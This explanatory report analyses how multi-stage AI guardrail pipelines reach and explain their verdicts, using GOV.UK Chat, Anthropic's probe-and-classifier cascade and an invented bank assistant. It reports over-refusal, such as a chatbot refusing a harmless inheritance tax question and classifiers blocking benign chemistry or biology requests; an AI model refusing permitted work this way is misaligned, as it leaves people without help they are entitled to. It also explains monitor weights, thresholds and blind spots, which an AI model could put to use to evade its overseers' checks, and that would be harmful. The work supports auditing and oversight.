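# Explaining the verdicts of multi-stage AI guardrail pipelines to auditors and affected users

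## What a guardrail pipeline is and what it means to explain its verdict

A guardrail is a check outside the main model of an AI service that inspects a request, an answer or an action and can change what happens to it. Many services now run several guardrails, in sequence or in parallel. Together with the rule that combines their results, these guardrails form a guardrail pipeline. When a pipeline blocks something, the affected user may want to know why. So may an auditor, which here means anyone outside the team running the system who is entitled to check it, such as internal audit, a regulator, a court or a court's expert. Both can find it hard to get an answer because the outcome depends on several components and the logic that joins them, and they seldom see either.

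### One request through GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat is a chatbot in the British government's mobile app that answers questions using official guidance. The Government Digital Service (GDS) builds it and has published a good deal about how it is built. GDS opened it to app users without publicity on 26 March 2026 and launched it officially on 14 May. In the weeks between, according to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), more than 7,800 people asked it over 15,000 questions.

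Suppose someone types a question about inheritance tax into GOV.UK Chat. The service first applies a fixed rule. According to DSIT's October 2025 transparency record, *GOV.UK Chat*, it uses regular expressions (patterns that match text of a given form) to search the question for phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers. If it finds any, it rejects the question and tells the user.

Language models run the remaining checks. One call checks for a jailbreak, an attempt to trick the system into an inappropriate or harmful response, and returns a pass or fail. Another call, the question router, sorts questions by intent, such as greetings, requests for advice and questions that guidance can answer. The router's model selects a response strategy from a predefined set, as GDS explains in *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), rather than following a fixed decision path. For a question that guidance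 can answer, the service retrieves relevant passages from GOV.UK, and the main model, a version of Anthropic's Claude, writes an answer from them.

Before the user sees that answer, a further call compares it with a numbered list of guardrails covering things like personal information, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric. According to GDS's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, a page for developers last updated in April 2026, the result is `False | None` if the answer is fine, or `True | "3, 4"` if, say, guardrails 3 and 4 fired. If the answer passes, the service shows it with links to its sources; otherwise it displays a message instead.

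Each check along this path is a stage, and a stage can also be a trained classifier or a human reviewer. A stage output is whatever a stage returns, such as a match, a fail or "3, 4". The combination rule is the logic that turns stage outputs into an outcome, including order, thresholds, exceptions and overrides. The verdict is what the whole pipeline did. In GOV.UK Chat the combination rule seems about as simple as it can be, since any one failure stops the answer. Even so, it adds delay. Users waited 10.7 seconds on average, and GDS writes in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) that showing the start of an answer early would mean redesigning some of the guardrails.

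### Kinds of verdict

Pipelines elsewhere do more than pass or block:

- Allow: GOV.UK Chat displays the answer as the main model wrote it.
- Alter: a university's assistant for questions about academic policy, the subject of *Carolina Guide* (2026), automatically corrects minor violations in a draft answer and rejects drafts with major ones.
- Hold for review: under a sample policy in *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026), an AI agent's command to delete a folder and everything inside it has to wait for a person's approval.
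- Switch model: the service hands the request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. This verdict is a fallback, and some users of OpenAI's coding tool Codex found out about theirs only from their own logs.
- Refuse: GOV.UK Chat turns away a question that contains an email address.
- Suspend the account: a provider shuts out a customer after, for instance, repeated attempts to obtain malware.

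Some steps are invisible to the user. Netresearch's *Guardrail pipeline for provider responses* (2026), a design record for an extension to the website software TYPO3, lists "retry" as a possible result of a check. A user who receives a response after a retry has no reason to suspect that there was an earlier attempt.

The combination rule deserves as much attention as the stages because it can produce verdicts that no single stage accounts for. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* adds up weighted risk ratings for the tool an agent calls, the arguments it passes and the context, and requires approval once the sum reaches a threshold. Three moderate ratings can reach that threshold even if none is alarming by itself. According to the documentation of Umbraco, another website system, an administrator can set a rule to redact text, but a check that runs on a language model cannot locate the exact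 words to remove, so at run time the rule gives a warning instead. An explanation based only on the administrator's settings would therefore get the outcome wrong.

### What the design record shows, and one blocked answer

GDS explained its reasons for the answer check in *Output guardrails*, a decision record dated 9 July 2024. Testers deliberately attacking the system had exposed problems that the team did not believe better prompts could fix. The team considered a separate model call for each guardrail, a single call with all the guardrails in one prompt, and a specially trained model. Separate calls were expected to be transparent and flexible, but they cost more and took longer. The single call was cheap and quick, but GDS noted that it would be less transparent and that such a complex prompt might fail. With a deadline for a live pilot ahead, GDS chose the single call, which at that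 time went to OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The team also chose to tell the user only that the answer had failed a guardrail, not which one. The 2026 developer page shows that the software identifies the guardrails by number, so the information exists inside the system whether or not the user receives it.

The decision record is good evidence about the design, especially because GDS lists what it left undone. GDS still needed to investigate the order and relative importance of the guardrails, and the rate of false positives, which are harmless requests that the pipeline treats as harmful.

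It can show nothing about one user's blocked answer, because it contains no individual cases and describes a call to a model that GDS has since replaced. GDS has made the program logic public, but *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* (2025) explains that the prompts and sensitive configuration stay private because testing had shown that the prompts would give an attacker a significant advantage. An outsider can therefore work out from the code that guardrail 3 can fire and how the software reports it, but not what guardrail 3 forbids.

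The evidence about a single case is stored in a database. DSIT states that the service keeps questions, answers and the details of individual model responses for 12 months, and that authorised members of the AI team can access them. It also states that the service stores a question after finding it valid and free of personal data. If that is the full procedure, the service does not store the text of a question that the first rule rejects. This is sensible for privacy, but it makes a mistaken rejection at that stage hard to investigate.

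Ruby Flanagan, a writer for the consumer organisation Which?, asked a chatbot how to reduce inheritance tax on an estate. It replied "I cannot give advice" or "I can't answer that". On the third attempt, she got a message that the response had not met the content guidelines because it might be unclear or misleading or might amount to professional advice, with a suggestion to rephrase. She rephrased, but the chatbot still would not answer.

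The early replies seem to have come from the router, which has a category for requests for advice, and the later message from the answer check. If so, the same question ended at different stages on different tries. This is a guess from the wording, which was all the user had, but GDS could look up which stage produced each reply.

### Three questions in one

"Why did the service block this?" can have three meanings. It can be about what happened, which a record answers by showing which stages ran, in which versions, what each returned and how the combination rule produced the verdict from those results. It can be about what caused the verdict, which a counterfactual explanation answers by stating what would have had to be different for the verdict to be different. It can also be about whether the verdict was right, which calls for a justification, meaning a defence of the rule and of its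 application to this case.

A small failure in a software test shows how the three differ. *AgentWall* (2026) presents a safety layer for AI agents that run on a person's own computer. The layer allows each command, denies it or asks the user, and it logs the time, the decision, the command and whether a policy or a rate limit was responsible. In one test, the layer denied a command that the policy's author had meant it to ask the user about.

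Such a log accurately shows that a policy denied the command, but it doesn't show the cause. The rules compared commands by their opening characters, and a path under a "deny" rule began with the same characters as a path under an "ask" rule. If the rules had compared whole paths, the user would have been able to decide.

Knowing what caused the denial doesn't settle whether it was justified. The denial was a mistake when judged by what the policy's author intended. *AgentWall* classifies it as a conservative error, one that reduced usability but not safety. A user whose job was left half finished might not find that an adequate justification.

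The same separation applies to Flanagan's inheritance tax question. Suppose the database entry for the third attempt reads `True | "3, 4"`, where 3 stands for advice and 4 for misleading content. The entry establishes what happened, but not which guardrail made the difference, since each might have stopped the answer alone (philosophers call this overdetermination). No log entry can establish whether a summary of published guidance on inheritance tax counts as professional advice, so someone has to argue for an answer.

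A record with no flags also doesn't show that an answer should have been allowed. In May 2026 the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), a British tax charity initiative, asked the GOV.UK chatbot whether capital gains tax would be due on a house given to a sister. The chatbot's pipeline, which held back another answer as possibly misleading, allowed the reply that no tax would arise. LITRG points out in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) that the law generally treats such a gift as a disposal at market value, so tax may well be due.

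### What an auditor needs and what a user needs

An auditor first needs evidence of the request, the stage outputs and the combination rule in force at the time, each with its version. GOV.UK Chat has moved from OpenAI's models to Anthropic's since 2024, and GDS built it to accept new models as they appear. DSIT gives the exact identifier of the main model used in the 2025 pilot, but a team can rewrite a guardrail prompt without changing the model. If a log entry omits the prompt's version, it does not show which check the answer failed.

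The evidence should also show who was responsible for decisions. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines an audit trail as a chronological, tamper-evident record that links technical decisions to the people who own, approve or waive them. GDS's decision record provides a small part of this, since it records that a deadline shaped the design. But GDS planned to rewrite parts of the code's history and drop old change requests when it opened the code, to keep the prompts private, and accepted that some of that history would be lost.

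The published figures don't establish the guardrails' error rates. GDS reports that all 508 jailbreak attempts across two pilots were stopped, which is reassuring but covers only the attempts somebody recognised. GDS singled out the false positive rate for attention in 2024, but the closest published number is an answer rate of 88% for questions within the chatbot's scope. The other 12% could have gone unanswered because the search found too little, the router misclassified the question, or a guardrail fired on a harmless answer. An auditor would want these unrelated failures counted separately.

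Finally, an auditor needs a way to test the account. The obvious method is replay, which means running the recorded request through the same versions again to see whether the verdict is the same. GDS's developers can copy the guardrail prompts into Anthropic's test environment, rerun a check and even ask the model for its reasoning, though text that a model writes afterwards is not a record of what happened. An outsider would need the private prompts to do the same. Testing guardrail 3 alone is also a different check from the original, because in the single-call design it shares its prompt with all the others.

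An affected user, the person whose request, account or application the verdict acted on, needs much less information, but needs it immediately. They need to know that a guardrail intervened, because otherwise a withheld answer looks the same as missing guidance. GOV.UK Chat gives some notice when it blocks, but does less to prepare users for this beforehand. *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (GDS, 2026) describes three introductory screens, which cover the chatbot's scope, its capacity for error and the use of conversation data, but don't mention withheld answers.

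The user also needs a true reason, one that identifies what actually made the difference. "Unclear or misleading, or professional advice" gives two possible reasons, and a user can do little without knowing which one applied. The least useful of these examples comes from the software company Twilio. Its error page *Guardrails response check failed* has separate headings for possible causes and possible solutions, but the only text under each is the same sentence stating that no further action is required.

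The user also needs to know what they can do about the verdict. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* attaches a hint to each decision, such as to keep a file path inside the permitted folder. After an out-of-scope refusal, *Carolina Guide* searches for related material that the assistant may discuss and offers new wordings only if it finds some. The advice to rephrase in Flanagan's case was given without such a check, and it did not help.

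When rewording fails, a remedy requires a person who can review the verdict. GOV.UK Chat has a feedback form, and its privacy notice, GDS's *GOV.UK Chat*, explains how users can request a copy of their personal data and complain about how it is handled. Under "appeals and review", however, DSIT states that the tool makes no decisions. This is defensible for a chatbot that summarises public guidance, since users can still easily read the guidance itself. It would be a poor answer to a driver locked out of work or a customer refused insurance, and in such cases the law may require reasons to be given.

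One document can seldom serve both auditors and affected users. Britain's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, which is mandatory for central government departments, exists to enable public scrutiny, and DSIT's entry explains how the chatbot works. But the entry is too general for an auditor examining a disputed verdict and far too long for someone who wants to know about inheritance tax. Adding detail would not fix this, because auditors need other people's conversations to estimate error rates and a guardrail's prompt to test it. No user should receive other people's conversations, and a prompt sent to every refused user would soon reach the people the guardrail is meant to stop.

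## Anthropic's two-stage classifier: one verdict computed from two scores

GOV.UK Chat's records can show a failed check, but a pipeline that adds stage outputs together may have no single check that failed. In January 2026, the AI company Anthropic published an unusually precise description of such a pipeline. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains how the pipeline blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and gives the weights it uses to combine two scores.

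### A cheap check on everything, a costly one on a few exchanges

Running a large classifier on every conversation takes a lot of compute, so the design uses a cascade. A lightweight first stage screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a second stage that is more accurate but needs more compute.

The stage that needs less computation is a linear probe. As a language model processes text, it produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, which gives one score for how harmful the exchange appears. Cunningham and colleagues set the weights by training the probe on exchanges labelled harmful or harmless. The main model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers estimate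 that the probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

The probe updates its score at each token while the model writes its answer. A running average smooths the scores, which makes it unlikely that a single odd token triggers anything. If the score exceeds a threshold, the exchange goes to the second stage, where a classifier derived from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, assesses the answer together with the question. The combination rule is then:

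final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In Anthropic's test, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the system flagged 0.05%. If both percentages are shares of the same set of exchanges, about 5,500 of every 100,000 exchanges went to the second stage and 50 ended in a refusal. The probe can be wrong often without doing much harm, because a false alarm at the first stage usually only uses some extra computing time.

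The second stage keeps the probe's score because the two components tend to make different mistakes. On a set of attempted jailbreaks, combining their scores let fewer attacks through than using either score alone. Equal weights came close to the best result there, so the probe's weight of 0.55 doesn't mean that it was judged more trustworthy.

### Where the 0.05% comes from

Cunningham and colleagues measured the flag rate on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. They used a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system processes real traffic without acting on the results. They define the rate as the proportion of queries refused. However, a chart caption in the same paper refers to refusals in the first week after deployment, and Anthropic announced the figure as a refusal rate "on harmless queries".

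The last description is the most misleading. To measure the refusal rate on harmless queries, someone has to decide which queries were harmless, and the paper doesn't report that anyone did this for this traffic. The 0.05% figure therefore shows only that false positives made up at most 0.05% of the traffic. They could have been anywhere from none to all of the refusals.

The paper's comparison of its 0.05% refusal rate with the predecessor's 0.38%, a drop of 87%, also needs care. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) took the older figure from a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. That figure is the increase in refusals over the same model without classifiers, about 19 conversations, and the system's rules covered only chemical weapons. When Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the earlier design, with rules for all four kinds of weapon,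 it refused 0.073% of production traffic. The new system refuses about a third less than that. An intermediate version without the probe refused only 0.036%, but cost about eight times as much to run as the new system.

### One verdict worked through

Anthropic has published the weights but not the thresholds, so this example uses invented scores and an invented threshold of 0.60. Suppose a chemistry student asks about a reaction. On a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), the probe returns 0.90 and the classifier 0.30:

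0.55 × 0.90 + 0.45 × 0.30 = 0.495 + 0.135 = 0.63

The system flags the exchange, although the classifier's score alone leaned towards harmless.

A counterfactual explanation is easy to compute here. With the classifier at 0.30, the verdict flips if the probe's score falls below (0.60 − 0.135) / 0.55, or about 0.845. With the probe at 0.90, it flips if the classifier's score falls below (0.60 − 0.495) / 0.45, or about 0.233. Both scores were necessary for the refusal, so it would be false to explain it as "the probe flagged it." The weights also mattered, because with equal weights the final score would be exactly 0.60, and the verdict would depend on whether a score equal to the threshold triggers a refusal.

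The verdict depends on the first threshold as well as the sum. Say the probe escalates at 0.50, and another exchange gets 0.45 from the probe. The classifier would have given it 0.95, for a final score of about 0.68. But because 0.45 is below the threshold, the classifier never runs, and the system allows the exchange.

An auditor could easily miss that Cunningham and colleagues average logits rather than scores between 0 and 1. The logit of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). It is zero at p = 0.5, and its magnitude grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1, so extreme scores have more influence than they would in an ordinary average. If the student's 0.90 and 0.30 are probabilities, their logits are 2.20 and −0.85. The weighted sum is 0.83, which converts back to a probability of about 0.70. The flip points also move, to about 0.807 for the probe and 0.144 for the classifier.

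| Probe | Classifier | Averaging the probabilities | Averaging the logits, then converting back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.63, flagged | 0.70, flagged |
| 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.60 (just below the threshold), allowed | 0.63, flagged |
| 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.60 (just below the threshold), allowed | 0.66, flagged |
| 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.58, allowed | 0.59, allowed |

An auditor who used the right scores and weights but the wrong scale would conclude from the two middle rows that the system had broken its own rule.

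Anthropic's design is harder to explain than some other cascades because often no single component settles the verdict. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that Google DeepMind tested for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. It has two thresholds on the probe's score. The system allows requests that score below the lower threshold and flags those above the upper one. In the uncertain band between them, a language model decides alone. A log of that system could always show which component decided.

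### What the student could learn from it

The operator could give the student a policy category and two scores. The category comes from what Anthropic calls a constitution, a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content that it uses to generate training examples. In the published extract, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, but acquiring restricted chemicals is not. Sharma and colleagues argue that anyone can understand the classifiers' intended behaviour by reading these categories, which is fair. But the classifier returns a harmfulness score, which doesn't identify the restricted category that the student's question supposedly fell into.

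The scores are exact, but they come with no explanation of why the activations scored high. Because the probe is a weighted sum, the operator could list what every activation contributed, but in the 27-billion-parameter example that would be about 188,000 unnamed contributions per token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, also cautions that an accurate probe establishes only a correlation, showing that information about harmfulness can be decoded from the activations. A score of 0.90 therefore means that the student's exchange resembled the harmful training examples in this respect, but it doesn't show what produced the resemblance. Anthropic likens the signal to Claude's "gut intuitions", in effect acknowledging that it comes without stated reasons.

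The log could record the token at which the score crossed the threshold, which would help distinguish a refusal triggered by the question from one triggered partway through the answer. That token could not be singled out as the cause, because the running average includes earlier scores and the activations depend on the preceding text.

The student also can't work out from the flip points how to rephrase, because the student can change only the wording, and new wording may change both scores at once. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) discusses the same difficulty with a bank's loan decisions. An applicant who learns that one change would have reversed the decision naturally assumes that similar or larger changes would too. This can be false for a model with a complicated boundary between yes and no. Likewise, if one wording passes, an even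 milder one may not.

Customers of Anthropic's current products receive no scores when a safety classifier refuses a request. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback*, the refusal comes with a category, such as "bio" or "cyber", and a stock explanation, for example that the request "could enable cyber harm". Both fields can be empty. The guide does not describe the classifiers' design, so they may not use this particular sum. It does acknowledge that beneficial work in the life sciences can trigger the "bio" category. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that a classifier's refusal carries its own marker, whereas a refusal by the main model arrives as ordinary text, so a developer can tell a user which of the two occurred.

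Scores, like guardrail prompts, could help people get past the check. This is a decent reason to withhold scores from users, but not from an auditor bound by confidentiality.

### What to log

To check the addition, an auditor needs both scores before rounding, their scale, the weights and both thresholds, all as they were when the verdict was computed. This record takes up only a few dozen bytes per exchange, so failing to keep it would be hard to excuse.

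To check the scores themselves, the auditor needs the full text, including the answer up to the point where the system stopped it, and the exact versions of the probe, the classifier and the main model. The main model is necessary because the probe's weights fit only that model's activations. Once the company retires the model, nobody can recompute the probe's score from the text. Storing the activations would avoid this problem, but Cunningham and colleagues found while developing their probes that moving saved activations in and out of storage took far more effort than recomputing them.

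Anthropic keeps the inputs and outputs of chats that its systems flag as violating its usage policy for up to two years, and the classification scores for up to seven. If it kept both for the full period, an auditor in year five could redo the calculation but could not test whether 0.90 was the right score, because the text would be gone.

Even with everything in place, a replay may not give the same result, because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the numerical format and on how many requests they process together. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured the effect by running probes on three open models under different settings. When the probe was applied to the user's prompt, only 0.076% of its verdicts changed between runs. When it was applied to the twentieth token of a newly generated answer, 2.8% changed. Nearly all of those changes came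 from runs in which the rounding had led the model to write different words. The verdict changed in 12.9% of those cases, compared with 0.15% of cases where the words stayed the same.

The answer should be stored and the probe run on the stored text, because the model may write a different answer if asked again. The log should also include the numerical format and the server settings. Khatri used small models and two easy tasks, sorting film reviews and spotting spam, and expects safety probes to be more sensitive. Verdicts close to the threshold are the most likely to change, and users have the most reason to dispute them.

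### Why error rates are easier to audit

Khatri's results also show that a system's overall accuracy can stay steady while individual verdicts change. At the twentieth token, accuracy moved by an average of 0.31 percentage points between runs, while the share of verdicts that changed was about nine times as large. Accuracy moved less because the changes went in both directions and mostly cancelled out. This is acceptable to an auditor of error rates but not to a user whose verdict changed.

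An auditor can estimate an error rate without knowing why the activations scored high. The auditor samples exchanges, has people judge which were harmful, and compares their judgements with the verdicts. At a flag rate of 0.05%, 5,000 random exchanges would contain two or three refusals, so the auditor should sample refusals separately. To look for missed harm, the auditor should also sample the roughly 94.5% of traffic that the probe never escalated. The log holds no classifier score for those exchanges, so someone would have to run the classifier on them.

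Anthropic also sets its thresholds statistically. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives on public collections of test prompts under fixed limits. Some mistakes are deliberate. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that a later model's classifier blocks even though they are very likely benign. So proving that the student's question was harmless would not prove that anything had malfunctioned.

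An overall rate can also obscure which users the errors affect. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in false positives on questions related to chemistry, and Cunningham and colleagues report that the probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A harmless question of this kind might get a high probe score and a low classifier score, as the student's did. An auditor could have chemists review all the refusals with that pattern. If a fifth were mistakes, Anthropic would have good reason to change the weights or retrain the probe, and the student would know there was a one in five chance that the refusal was wrong.

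## A bank assistant with four rules: finding which rule decided

The chemistry student's refusal depended on both scores, so a large enough change to either one would have reversed it. But in a pipeline of separate blocking rules, two rules can each be enough to block a request. Removing only one of them leaves the request blocked, which makes it hard to say which rule decided. The following example uses invented rules and scores so that a reader can check every possibility.

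A customer pastes an email into a bank's AI assistant and asks it to send £4,000 to the account named in the email. The customer has never paid this account before and is using a device that the bank has not verified. The assistant's guardrail pipeline runs four rules in this order:

1. Block the request if its injection score is 0.80 or more. The score estimates whether the text contains a prompt injection, meaning planted instructions that try to take control of an AI system. Here it is 0.86.
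2. Require a staff member's approval for a payment above £2,500 to a new payee.
3. Lift rule 2 if the device is verified.
4. Block the request if its fraud score is 0.70 or more. Here it would be 0.74.

The pipeline stops at the first block. If nothing blocks the request, the payment waits for approval when rule 2 applies and goes through when it doesn't.

Rule 1 blocks this request, so the other three rules never run and the fraud model never computes its score of 0.74. The log lists one rule, one score and one verdict, all of them correct.

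### Why "remove the pasted text" is false advice

An employee who reads that log will probably tell the customer to remove the pasted text and try again. Suppose the customer does, and the injection score drops to 0.05. Rule 1 now passes the request. Rule 2 requires approval, rule 3 doesn't help because the device is still unverified, and rule 4 blocks the payment. The customer followed the bank's advice and got the same verdict, for a reason nobody had mentioned.

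To find a change that works, the bank has to alter the request and rerun the whole pipeline. The table assumes that the fraud model uses the amount and the device but not the email.

| Request | Injection score | Fraud score | Approval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As sent | 0.86 | not computed | not checked | block, rule 1 |
| £2,500 instead of £4,000 | 0.86 | not computed | not checked | block, rule 1 |
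| Email removed | 0.05 | 0.74 | required | block, rule 4 |
| Email removed, £3,000 | 0.05 | 0.68 | required | hold, rule 2 |
| Email removed, £2,500 | 0.05 | 0.66 | not required | allow |
| Email removed, £4,000, verified device | 0.05 | 0.61 | lifted | allow |

The "allow" at £2,500 depends on the fraud model. Rule 2 covers only payments above £2,500, so it doesn't apply to the lower amount, but rule 4 would still have blocked the payment if the fraud score had dropped only to 0.71. Someone has to run the model on the changed request to find out the verdict.

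### How order and exceptions change the answer

If the bank moved rule 4 to the front, the pipeline would still block the original request, but the log would list the fraud score and omit the email. The customer would then hear a different reason for the block.

The order of the rules also changes which requests each rule covers. *Conflict-Free Policy Languages for Probabilistic ML Predicates* (2026) describes a firewall convention in which each rule implicitly excludes whatever higher-priority rules have already caught. Under this convention, rule 4 blocks requests with a fraud score of at least 0.70 and an injection score below 0.80. An auditor who counts rule 4's blocks will therefore underestimate how many requests looked fraudulent.

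A pipeline can keep the order of its checks from affecting the verdict by running them all and taking the strictest result. *MAS-Guard* (2026), a guardrail framework for systems of several AI agents, ranks its decisions from strictest to least strict: block the action, ask the user to confirm it, give the agent feedback so it can correct itself, or allow the action. The bank's pipeline also ranks a block above a requirement for staff approval, and it stops at the first block because no later result could be stricter. If it stopped at the first intervention of any kind, and rule 2 came first, the same £4,000 payment would wait for approval. A staff member might then release it without seeing either score.

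Exceptions are easier to get wrong. Rule 3 can lift an approval requirement only after rule 2 has imposed one. If a programmer put rule 3 first, there would be no requirement to lift yet, and customers with verified devices would still have to wait for approval. If the programmer instead wrote rule 3 as "skip the remaining checks", customers with verified devices would also skip the fraud check.

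In Netresearch's first design for its TYPO3 extension, the guardrails ran too late, after another layer had saved the model's response for reuse. One guardrail masks passwords and similar secrets, so the user saw the masked version while the secret stayed in storage for up to 24 hours. Netresearch corrected the order a day after recording the original decision. After masking, the pipeline continues, and a later guardrail may still deny the response. According to the same record, the software's telemetry counts a denial as a successful run because the model provider did return a response. An auditor searching the telemetry for failures would therefore find no denials.

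A different combination rule lets a fixed rule override a model's verdict. Temporal's *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, the workflow software company's example for developers, has Claude classify a user's text as safe, needing review or blocked. Fixed rules then search the text for banned keywords, phone numbers and email addresses. In the sample output, Claude classifies a promotional message as safe, but a fixed rule blocks it because it contains an email address. The record keeps Claude's reasoning beside the override, which is good practice because an auditor can see both the disagreement and which verdict was applied.

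The record is less complete when Claude and the fixed rules would both block a message. If Claude's classification is "block", Temporal's code returns it without running the fixed rules. If a message is abusive and also contains an email address, the record will give only Claude's reason, and a user who removes the abuse but leaves the address will probably be blocked again.

Stopping early saves money. The documentation of Conductor, an open-source workflow system, recommends running the cheapest of four checks first so that text a simple pattern can catch never reaches a model. Each check records its own verdict, so the record is missing verdicts from any checks that were skipped. The bank could still run the remaining rules on blocked requests to record their verdicts, which would cost little if blocks are rare.

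### Three tests of which rule decided

The table above shows the effect of changing the request, which a customer can do. An auditor can also keep the request the same and switch rules on or off. With n rules there are 2 to the power n combinations, so four rules need 16 runs. Here, the 12 combinations that include rule 1 or rule 4 all end in a block. Of the other four, two hold the payment for approval and two allow it.

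The simplest test, which lawyers call "but for", is to check whether the pipeline would still have blocked the payment without a given rule. Without rule 1, rule 4 would have run and blocked it. Without rule 4, rule 1 would still have blocked it. No single rule therefore counts as responsible under this test. Switching off both rules changes the verdict from "block" to "hold", so the pair did make the difference. This is called overdetermination, and detecting it requires testing the two rules as a unit.

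*Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2005) offers a way around this. In one example, two fires are approaching a house, and fire A burns it down just before fire B arrives. Most people, and many juries, would call fire A the actual cause, even though fire B would have burned the house down anyway. Halpern and Pearl check whether the outcome depends on the suspected cause under some contingency, such as firefighters arriving between the two fires, but they exclude contingencies that interfere with the process actually under way.

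Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives a simpler version with three conditions:

- The supposed cause and the outcome both happened.
- If some set of other variables, possibly empty, is frozen at the values they actually had, changing the supposed cause makes the outcome disappear.
- No smaller part of the supposed cause would satisfy the first two conditions.

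The bank's pipeline needs only a few variables. Let I be 1 if the injection score is high enough to block, and F be 1 if the fraud score is. Let B1 and B4 be 1 if rules 1 and 4 actually block. Then:

B1 = I

B4 = F and not B1

block = B1 or B4

In the actual case, I, F and B1 are 1, and B4 is 0 because rule 4 never ran. To test rule 1, we freeze B4 at 0 and change I to 0. The block disappears, so the high injection score is an actual cause. To test rule 4, we change F to 0. The block remains whichever other variables we freeze, so the fraud score is not a cause.

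The equations have the same structure as Halpern's example of two children throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters the bottle before Billy's arrives, so her throw is the cause, even though his would have shattered the bottle if hers had not. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) calls this pattern preemption, in which two routes could each have produced the outcome but only one did.

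If the bank instead ran all four rules before deciding, both rules would block and neither would preempt the other. Halpern's example of this is a forest fire started by lightning and an arsonist's match, either of which would have been enough. Under his modified definition, the lightning and the match together are the cause and each is part of it, whereas each is a cause under the earlier versions.

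The answer also depends on which variables the analyst includes. Halpern shows that if the forest-fire model gains a variable for the match starting the fire without lightning, the lightning becomes the only cause. Halpern and Pearl regard this dependence as a strength, because it lets people argue about which model better represents the situation. That argument could be long when it concerns a person's motives, but it should be short for the bank, because the order in which software runs its rules is a matter of fact. An analysis that leaves out that order misrepresents the pipeline.

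The third method, the Shapley value, comes from the theory of cooperative games and divides the credit for a result among the contributors. For rule i among n rules, it is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of rules other than i, and |S| is the number of rules in S. v(S) is 1 if the pipeline blocks the request with only the rules in S switched on, and 0 otherwise. The rules can be switched on one at a time in any order, and the fraction is the share of those orders in which exactly the rules in S come before i.

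Rule 1 changes the result from 0 to 1 only when S contains neither rule 1 nor rule 4, so S can be empty, rule 2, rule 3, or rules 2 and 3 together. The weights for these sets are 1/4, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/12, so rule 1 gets 1/2. This matches how often rule 1 comes before rule 4, which is in half of all possible orders. By the same calculation, rule 4 also gets 1/2, and rules 2 and 3 get 0.

| Method | Pipeline stops at the first block | Pipeline runs every rule |
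|---|---|---|
| But for | neither rule alone | neither rule alone |
| Actual causation (2015 version) | rule 1 | rules 1 and 4 together |
| Shapley value | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |

Only actual causation distinguishes between the two designs. The Shapley value averages over hypothetical orders of the rules, so it gives half the credit here to a rule that never ran. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026) presents this averaging as an advantage when dividing a forecasting error among three models of credit losses, because it keeps an arbitrary order from affecting the result, but the order of the bank's rules isn't arbitrary.

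For the customer, though, actual causation can be the more misleading answer. Rule 1 did cause the block, but a customer told this could wrongly conclude that changing whatever triggered Rule 1 would get the request through.

### Naming the outcome, and counting exceptions

So far the outcome being explained has been "blocked". If the customer complains that the payment didn't go through immediately, rule 2 matters as well, because it would have held the payment even without the two blocks. Rules 1, 2 and 4 are then each sufficient for the outcome, and each gets a Shapley value of 1/3. Readers can't check an explanation against either set of numbers unless it specifies which outcome it explains.

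Exceptions can receive negative credit. In the last row of the earlier table, the customer has removed the email and sends £4,000 from a verified device. For the outcome "held", rule 2 gets +1/2 and rule 3 gets −1/2. These add up to zero because the pipeline did not hold the payment. A log that recorded only interventions would contain nothing about this payment, so an auditor could not tell that an exception had let it through.

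### Tests on larger pipelines

Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Makes the Decision?*, applied all three methods to a pipeline they built to flag suspicious Bitcoin transactions. A language model judges each transaction, and a gate downgrades the model's flag if the regulations the model cites do not support it. A fixed rule can then flag the transaction anyway if a linked wallet has a risk score of at least 0.90. The researchers replaced the components' outputs with neutral ones and reran the pipeline for every combination of replacements.

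Over 120 cases, the pipeline flagged a transaction with an average probability of 0.587. The fixed rule's Shapley value was +0.554, about 94% of the total. The judge's was +0.119, all from false alarms on lawful transactions, and the gate's was −0.087 because it cancelled most of those false alarms. These values measure each component's influence on the verdict, not whether it was right. In the 40 hardest cases, the fixed rule fired on only four of the eight transactions that were themselves illicit.

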